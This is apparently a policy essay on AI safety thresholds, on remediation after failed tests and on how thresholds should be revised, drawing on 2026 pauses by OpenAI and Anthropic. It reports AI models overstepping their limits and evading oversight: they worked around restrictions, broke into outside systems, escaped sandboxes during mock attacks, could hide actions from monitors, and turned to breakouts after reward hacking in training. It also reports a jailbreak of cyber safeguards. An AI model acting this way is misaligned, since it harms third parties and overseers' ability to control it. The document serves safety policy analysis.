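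Waiting for a second bad round before imposing a ban would be too lenient for severe AI risks. A laboratory's wrong blood result usually harms one patient, while a model that explains how to make a nerve agent could help kill many people. The rest of the laboratory rules suit AI well. Combined with the Code, they suggest a seven-part plan, which the table below applies to the chat model that fell to 95%.

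| Part | What the plan has to settle | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | What the provider stops, and how fast | Only vetted chemists can ask chemistry questions, from the day of the failed test |
| Cause | Why the model failed, and the evidence for that | An update weakened the filter on requests disguised as homework; with the old filter back in place, the model refuses 99% again |
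| Correction | The change that removes the cause | A retrained filter, and a check on every later update |
| New test | Fresh material, with the passing score set in advance | Two rounds of 1,000 new requests, with at most 12 answers in each |
| Sign-off | Who can lift the restriction | The company's safety officer, after an outside tester confirms the result |
| Deadline | What happens if the repair takes too long | After 30 days the whole model goes off sale |
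| Disclosure | Who learns about the failure, and when | The regulator within 24 hours; the public when the restriction begins, and again with the new results |

Missing the deadline must leave the provider worse off. If the restriction ended after 30 days, the provider could wait it out. In the example, the restriction tightens instead, so the provider has a reason to hurry but not to claim a repair it hasn't finished.

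The new test also has to cover more than the old failure. A filter retrained on requests disguised as homework will probably catch them, but it might now miss requests disguised as fiction. The company should therefore rerun the requests that the system originally failed on and also repeat the full test with new ones.

### The stops of 2026

Before 2026 there were few real examples to compare with such a plan. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training, testing or access several times, and the US government forced one withdrawal.

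| Case | Failure | Who found it | What stopped | Condition for resuming | New test published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model (disclosed 20 July) | It worked around its restrictions while staff were using it | OpenAI | All internal use | Stronger safeguards, tried out on earlier failures | Described, without totals |
| OpenAI, August | Models under test broke into another company's systems | The victim reported the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own models | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Tighter isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | None in the announcement |
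| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | OpenAI | Training and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Repair of flaws found in mock attacks | Findings described |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | The public release planned for October | None known | None known |
| Anthropic (post of 31 August) | Models under test entered real computer systems | Anthropic, and in a separate case AISI | Cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | New isolation and live monitoring, with manual review for some environments | Results described |
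| Claude Fable 5 | A jailbreak got past its cyber safeguards | Amazon researchers | Access for all users, from 12 June to 1 July | Removal of the government's export controls | One figure: the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |

OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is the fullest public example of a developer stopping a model, repairing it and restarting it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

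One of these low-severity actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out and did no damage. In another case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. If OpenAI graded these actions by their results and not by what the model attempted, it credited its safeguards with outcomes that were due to luck. OpenAI also did not report how many bad actions the safeguards caught or missed, and it published its account several weeks after restoring access.

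The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Safety research was the first to move to new, more secure environments. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

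Starting with a small run is sensible because a mistake there should be easier to contain. But OpenAI asked only for "more evidence of alignment" before the big run. It didn't state how much, so when it restarted that run on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026), outsiders had no stated level to compare the evidence with.

OpenAI's September pause is also over. The company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI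 fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for an agent to escape without the company's monitors noticing.

That is a weaker finding than no way out at all, because an agent might still get out by a difficult route or one the monitors would notice. OpenAI could reasonably accept this if its monitors are good enough to stop such an agent in time. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this. An outside check of the monitors would be a good condition for the next restart.

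Anthropic did the most to establish a cause. It suspected that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to its incidents. It tested this by training a model on 80 such environments and putting it through simulations of that summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems outside it. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that cheating caused the real incidents. Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

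Anthropic had already tried to correct the problem once. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found faults in more than 10% of the environments, and allowed the faulty ones back only after repairs. The incidents came to light anyway. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated checks as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use. A remediation plan therefore also needs a rule for overruling warnings, such as requiring a second reviewer.

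Anthropic also admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a misconfigured task that can be completed only by breaking the rules. Developers should add a permanent test like this after every serious failure. They may not learn of the next failure from its victims. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reviewing its own records, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

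A missed bar is far easier to deal with before launch than after it, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the simplest case. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI gave up the planned release after internal safety tests. No customer had the model, so OpenAI did not have to recall it or cut off anyone's access.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes the order, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian report, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

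Anthropic argued that the order was out of proportion. The jailbroken model had found some software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. The jailbreak would therefore score low on Anthropic's four-point scale for what it added to existing tools. The company said that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

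The government may have had unpublished reasons, and Anthropic was hardly a neutral judge, but outsiders couldn't tell which bar Fable 5 had missed or what would allow its return. Anthropic trained a new filter, which also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it's hard to see why a withdrawal was necessary. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on new releases and to report malicious activity. Those commitments may be worthwhile, but they wouldn't fix a jailbreak.

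### What the law can compel

Most of these stops were voluntary, but in the EU a regulator can force one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about a general-purpose model or access to it, or have it recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

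These powers enforce the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but the European Union (2025) says providers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the Act. A company that ignores its remediation plan would therefore weaken its claim that it complies, though it would not automatically owe a fine. A company that never signed the Code can try to show in some other way that it manages its risks.

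California's SB 53 deals more directly with broken commitments. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it explained that companies would have to honour the commitments in their published frameworks or face monetary penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Developers must also report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law doesn't give the state the power to take a model off the market.

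A law that penalises a company for breaking its own framework rewards vague drafting, unless it also prescribes what the framework must contain. A promise to stop sales within 24 hours of a failed test is easy to break, while the loose wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks is almost impossible to break. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would prescribe some of the content, because it defines a safety framework as a policy that includes criteria for pausing training or deployment.

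Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a retest, though someone else would have to act on the finding. The voluntary commitment that leading US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but breaking it carries no legal penalty.

The June order showed that the US government can already force a model off the market in practice, using powers designed for exports. Anthropic has proposed a much narrower route. Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would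 also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the department. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The House's FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would let the government halt dangerous deployments, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes.

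Going through a court has some merit. A judge would have made the government explain its case against Fable 5, and Anthropic could have shown that weaker models found the same flaws. The company would also have had more than 90 minutes. Businesses that rely on a model need some protection against losing it overnight without explanation.

However, the draft's court procedure would hardly ever apply, because the government would have to prove that a billion-dollar disaster was about to happen. The jailbreak of Fable 5, as Anthropic describes it, would have fallen far short of that threshold, and the incidents behind the summer's pauses probably would have too. Estimates of such risks can differ by a factor of a thousand, so a company's lawyers could always find an expert to dispute the government's figure. A minimum bar should stop a model well before a disaster is imminent, so this procedure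 couldn't enforce one.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports critics' objection that the draft makes a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price because they would need no licence. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could undo parts of the California and Illinois laws.

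It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered the company's call for that power. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it. The announced change doesn't concern the threshold for suspending a model.

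### Automatic or discretionary consequences

A company or a government can set the consequence of a missed bar in advance, or it can decide after the bar is missed. OpenAI mostly leaves the decision until then. It promises to "respond appropriately" to an unacceptable risk, "including by slowing or stopping" its work. It has acted on that promise, so a company that keeps its discretion can still act.

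OpenAI's long-running model is the best argument for discretion. The company's existing tests had not captured the model's failures, so a rule tied to those tests would not have stopped anything. People noticed the problem and used their judgment.

Automatic rules also produce false alarms. Suppose a model has to pass 20 independent tests, and a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck. That safe model will fail at least one test 64% of the time, so withdrawing it after every failure would be unreasonable. A severe penalty also gives testers a reason not to find failures, as Holden Karnofsky argues about pauses.

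On the other hand, discretion leaves the decision with people who lose money by stopping. Suppose a company receives a warning about a model it is selling. Taking the model offline would cost the company $20 million a day. If the warning is correct, leaving it online would cause $1 billion of harm a day, mostly to other people. Stopping is worthwhile for society if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being correct ($20 million ÷ $1 billion). But if the company expects to pay for only a twentieth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, stopping is worthwhile for the company only above 40%. Even honest managers who use the company's figures would leave the model online at a 30% chance that the warning is correct.

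By the same calculation, the model should come back once investigators have reduced the chance to below 2%. That requires positive evidence that the warning was false or that the repair worked, not just a few days of inconclusive investigation.

OpenAI already has a small rule of this kind. Since August, its monitoring system has alerted staff when a model in training or testing seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous. The rule is easier to follow because pausing one activity costs far less than withdrawing a product.

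Developers can therefore combine the two approaches. A missed bar should quickly and automatically trigger a limited response, either narrower access or a paused run, followed by a retest. Managers should be free to do more than the rule requires, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but not less. Lifting the restriction should depend on the result of a new test and on a decision by someone other than the people who want the model back in use.

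A government could work the same way, with the power to restrict a model for 72 hours based on a credible report. After that, it would have to show a judge that the model misses a published bar or let the order lapse. If it showed this, the model would have to pass a new test before the company could restore full access. The published bar could be much lower than a billion-dollar disaster, because the judge would have to check a test result, not predict a catastrophe. Under this rule, users might have regained access to Fable 5 after three days instead of nineteen. If the restriction had lasted longer, they would at least have known which test the model had failed.

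## Revising thresholds as systems change

AI thresholds go out of date in three ways. The provider may change the model, the test may no longer distinguish strong models from weaker ones, or the people who use and attack the model may change while the model stays the same.

A changed model is the easiest of these to notice, since the provider makes the change. A model can change without becoming a new version. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, lists further training, access to more tools and extra computing power among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. A model that could only describe a hacking technique in January may be able to carry it out in June if the provider has since given it a command line. Under the Code, a provider that deliberately makes such a change must complete a new full assessment before customers get the changed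 model.

### Tests that models outgrow

Cybench, the set of hacking exercises mentioned earlier, is one example. The leading models already solve about 93% of it, far above the 60% trigger in the first section's fictional rule, so nobody could use it to set a second trigger for much greater skill.

METR has the same problem with time horizons. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anterola and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only a few of METR's tasks are still too hard for the best models. The hypothetical 20- and 40-hour triggers discussed earlier exceed the 16-hour limit, so a company couldn't use either until someone built longer tasks.

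A low score on a fair test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. Once models score that high, companies can no longer use the test to rule out danger. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records one response. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began requiring a positive argument that its models were well short of each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This is a sensible response to tests that stop being informative, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed score to check.

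A test that has become too easy for models can also cause false alarms. OpenAI has acknowledged that models have mastered a set of long written questions about biological threats. Anterola and colleagues leave those questions out of their main indicators because a trigger that counted them could fire even if no model had made an attack more likely to succeed.

When a test becomes too easy, testers usually replace it with a harder one, but they need to link the two while models still get different scores on the old test. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on the old test and 20%, 35% and 50% on the new one. A trigger at 80% on the old test then corresponds to about 35% on the new one. If the testers wait until every model scores 99% on the old test, they can no longer make this conversion.

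### More users at the same failure rate

ChatGPT has grown from 100 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. Suppose that one user in 10,000 sends a dangerous request each week, and that society tolerates ten answers a week to such requests. (Both figures are invented.)

| | 100 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests a week | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Answers at a failure rate of 0.1% | 10 | 120 |
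| Failure rate that keeps the answers at ten | 0.1% | about 0.0083% |
| Test requests without a failure needed to show this | about 3,000 | about 36,000 |

If the number of users grows twelvefold and use per person stays constant, the permitted failure rate must fall to a twelfth to keep dangerous answers from increasing. A provider that kept its rate at 0.1% would have met the same bar every year while dangerous answers rose from 10 to 120 a week. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of risk for this kind of reason.

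The calculation works better for common harms, such as fraud or bad advice to people in distress, than for the rarest ones. A group trying to make a nerve agent could already have had an account when ChatGPT had 100 million users, and another billion users, mostly with everyday requests, would include few such groups.

A limit on only the number of failures would also let small providers fail at a higher rate. In this example, a company with one million users would receive 100 dangerous requests a week and could answer ten of them without exceeding the limit. People with bad intentions would soon learn to use that company. A minimum bar should therefore cap both the rate and the number. The 0.1% cap would then be the stricter limit for the small company, and the cap of ten answers would be stricter for ChatGPT.

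Better attacks can have the same effect as more users. If a new jailbreaking program doubles the share of dangerous requests that get an answer, an unchanged model that met a 0.1% bar with a failure rate of 0.06% now misses it. The provider will find out only if it monitors the model after release. In July, the EU's AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

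### Ways of keeping up

Nine of twelve company policies specify how often to evaluate models, according to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues. Under the Code, companies run quick tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. They also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

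A retesting schedule can follow the calendar or the model's progress, and from October 2024 Anthropic used both. It retested after a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements made since the main training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold a year, the gain takes 3.8 months, so the tests automatically come sooner. If tests were instead held every six months, the same change in growth would raise the gain between them from threefold to ninefold.

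Retesting catches changes in a model better than changes in its use. A company can skip the Code's six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even if it has many more users. A separate rule requires an update when use changes materially, but the company has to notice the change and judge it material. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that the Code also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where automated AI research would begin.

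The thresholds also need checking. The Code requires a company to review its framework at least once a year, and the review has to consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following year.

A year can be too long to wait between threshold reviews. Claude Mythos Preview appeared 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored 16 points higher on a general index of AI ability. A gain of that size had taken Anthropic's models 357 days in 2024 and early 2025. A company that reviewed its thresholds in November 2025 and then waited a year would not have reviewed them again until seven months after Mythos Preview appeared.

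Forecasts should give earlier warning. The Code requires companies to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier any of them has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. For the main risks, the company must also define at least one measurable tier that its model hasn't reached, so if a model passes the top tier, the company has to write a new one.

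People usually forecast by extending a trend, so their forecasts go wrong when progress speeds up, which is also when the company has the least time to build safeguards. Opus 4.5 scored 145 on the index in November 2025. At the earlier pace of about 16 points a year, Anthropic would have reached 161 in mid-November 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it on 7 April. It would be safer to have the safeguards ready early, for example by the date when the forecast gives a 10% chance of having reached the tier.

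The Code also requires less work for models that add little risk. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no other sign of a material increase in risk. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

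This rule is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. But it would miss real gains on a test that has become too easy, because two models can both score 93% on Cybench even when one is much better at hacking. A reference model doesn't need a full assessment under the Code if it was on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

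These rules apply only to companies that sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### A threshold for automated AI research

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but the threshold for automated AI research can also depend on how fast models are improving. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, other dangers could arrive sooner than planned. But a company needs a normal pace of progress to judge whether progress has become too fast, and that normal pace can change.

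Anthropic's threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic uses "double the rate of progress" to mean making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two normal years bring an 81-fold increase, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

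Anthropic has struggled to define the baseline for measuring progress. In April 2026, it used the pace it would expect without much help from AI. In July, it added a second baseline, the fastest pace it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both.

Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and that AI research tools bring it back to ninefold. The pace is double what it would have been, because two years of threefold progress now take one year (3 × 3 = 9). That could have met the April definition, but it doesn't meet the July one, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is a fair reason if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but half of a company's progress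 could then come from AI without the company crossing the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a version that outsiders could check. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the normal pace for at least three months, and the procedure has three steps:

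1. Measure progress on an index that combines many tests. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, because Epoch can add harder tests as models outgrow the old ones.
2. Calculate the normal pace from a fixed past period, such as 2024.
3. Take the company's newest leading model and its leading model from at least three months earlier, calculate the gain per year, and divide it by the normal pace.

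The past period used for comparison has to stay fixed because a moving one can hide acceleration. If the pace of progress rises by 40% every year, comparing each year with the one before always gives a ratio of 1.4 and never shows a doubling. Compared with the first year, the pace is 1.96 times as fast after two years and 2.74 times after three.

They tried the procedure on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index:

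| Comparison | Gain | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 days | 16.4 |
| New pace: Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 days | 43.6 |

The new pace is 2.66 times the normal one, so Mythos Preview did not cross the fivefold threshold. The pace did more than double, but over less than five months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained doubling.

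The result depends heavily on the normal pace, which here comes from just two models. If that pace were below 8.7 points a year instead of 16.4, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues allow either 2024 or the longer period from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, and they note that 2024 gives a higher figure if progress had already sped up by then. The result also depends on release dates. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 60 days, the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.84. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors may need to see a company's models before release.

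Their threshold also misses slower acceleration. They chose five times the normal pace for three months because it yields one extra year's worth of progress, as much as Anthropic's doubling yields in a year. But a company that progressed at three times the normal pace for five years would be ten years ahead of the trend without crossing the threshold. A better trigger would be a total of one year's worth of extra progress, however long it took to accumulate. Counting from Opus 4.5, Anthropic was about 0.6 of a year ahead when Mythos Preview came out.

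Any such measure will also lag, because it detects progress made before the newest model was available to help with research. And an index can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, since it brings the other dangers closer.

### Should a minimum bar move?

The case for moving a bar and the case against it rest on these claims:

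1. A threshold suits the models, tests and use of the time when somebody wrote it.
2. All of these can change within months.
3. A threshold that never moves will therefore end up stopping nothing, or stopping the wrong things.
4. A company that can move its own threshold has the most reason to loosen it when a model is about to miss it.
5. Outsiders often can't tell a convenient change from an honest correction.

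Cybench, ChatGPT's growth and Mythos Preview all support the first two claims. The third is true of tests and failure rates, but not necessarily of the harm they are meant to limit. If society tolerated ten dangerous answers a week when ChatGPT had 100 million users, having twelve times as many users is not by itself a reason to tolerate 120. One could argue for raising the limit because more people now benefit, just as a country with more drivers accepts more accidents. That may be a good argument, but somebody should make it openly, because a fixed failure rate allows more dangerous answers as use grows, even if nobody decided to raise the limit.

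The fourth claim concerns incentives, and Anthropic's detailed changelog offers some evidence on it:

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months of later improvements before a retest, instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without help leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | The level it had chosen did not call for those safeguards |
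| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify when stronger safeguards are necessary |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The few employees able to steal a model add little risk |
| May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To match the intended danger better |
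| July 2026 | Progress in AI must also double relative to the fastest past pace | Looser | A steady trend is not runaway acceleration |

Each reason is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But most of these changes loosened a rule, and some came at convenient times. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders the same month it first put that level of protection into effect. It reworded the threshold for novel weapons a month after conceding that many models already met the old wording, read literally. Companies often discover that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith. It does support the fifth claim, because an honest correction and a convenient one would be hard to tell apart in the changelog.

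### The missing cyber category

Anthropic's removal of its cyber category is the clearest test of these claims. The company's May 2025 policy listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible serious risk, but described the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling the threshold or the safeguards. The July version has no cyber threshold either.

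The July policy doesn't explain the omission, but it suggests two possible reasons. It focuses on the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks are much less severe. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Neither reason is fully convincing. An attack that shut down a country's power and banks could well destabilise other countries too. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it has kept that threshold and revised it twice.

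*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post about the policy's rewrite, refers to the old version's escape clause about competitors. That clause wouldn't explain the cyber decision, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had cyber thresholds.

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company restricted access voluntarily, but its policy would have let it lift the restriction the next day.

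Anthropic never had a minimum bar for cyber, so it did not abandon one. The old wording gave no level for a model to reach, so keeping it would not have stopped any release. It would only have shown that a decision was overdue. To prevent this kind of drift, a policy needs a deadline for turning each category it names into a threshold, as well as a rule against quietly removing one.

### A bar that can only tighten

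One remedy sets different rules for changing minimum bars and targets. The company can tighten a minimum bar at any time but can loosen one only if an outside reviewer agrees. Targets change on a set date, by a formula the company published in advance.

Under this rule, Anthropic could have added its March 2025 threshold immediately. A reviewer would probably have approved the longer interval between tests, since the company had evidence that the shorter interval was hurting test quality. Anthropic would have found it harder to justify excluding insiders in the month that the protections took effect. The reviewer could also have refused to let Anthropic drop the cyber category until it proposed a replacement or explained why it had none.

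The rule needs a clear definition of loosening. It must cover removing a category and raising a capability threshold, because a higher threshold allows a model more dangerous ability before the safeguards apply. Any rewording that isn't plainly stricter should go to the reviewer. When a company replaces a test, the reviewer should check how the old trigger was converted to the new scale. In the earlier example, 80% on the old test corresponded to 35% on the new one, so a new trigger of 45% would be looser, although an outsider might think it stricter because the number is lower and the test looks tougher.

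There are two serious objections to making a bar hard to loosen. First, a company may start with a lax bar, promising 97% when it thinks 99% is right but might prove impractical. The rule therefore works best when the first bar is based on how much harm is tolerable, and the company doesn't make that judgment alone. Second, mistakes become hard to undo. A filter that blocks too many harmless chemistry questions does damage while the reviewer deliberates. The reviewer should have a deadline, but if the deadline passes without agreement, the old bar should stay in force. Otherwise the company would gain by dragging out the review.

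The choice of reviewer matters as much as the rule. Anthropic's policy already describes suitable reviewers for its risk reports. They have experience testing for dangerous abilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and careers that don't depend on pleasing AI companies. The policy asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They currently have no say over changes to thresholds, which need only the board's approval after consultation with the company's trust. Giving them a say would require only a small change to the policy, but the company would no longer have the final word on its own minimum.

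Targets need less protection because missing one doesn't stop a release. A company could recalculate them every January and July from the latest shared test results. With the dates and the formula fixed in advance, nobody could postpone the calculation until a weak model had launched. A recalculated target might fall, for instance because the best provider had left the market, but the minimum bar would stay the same.
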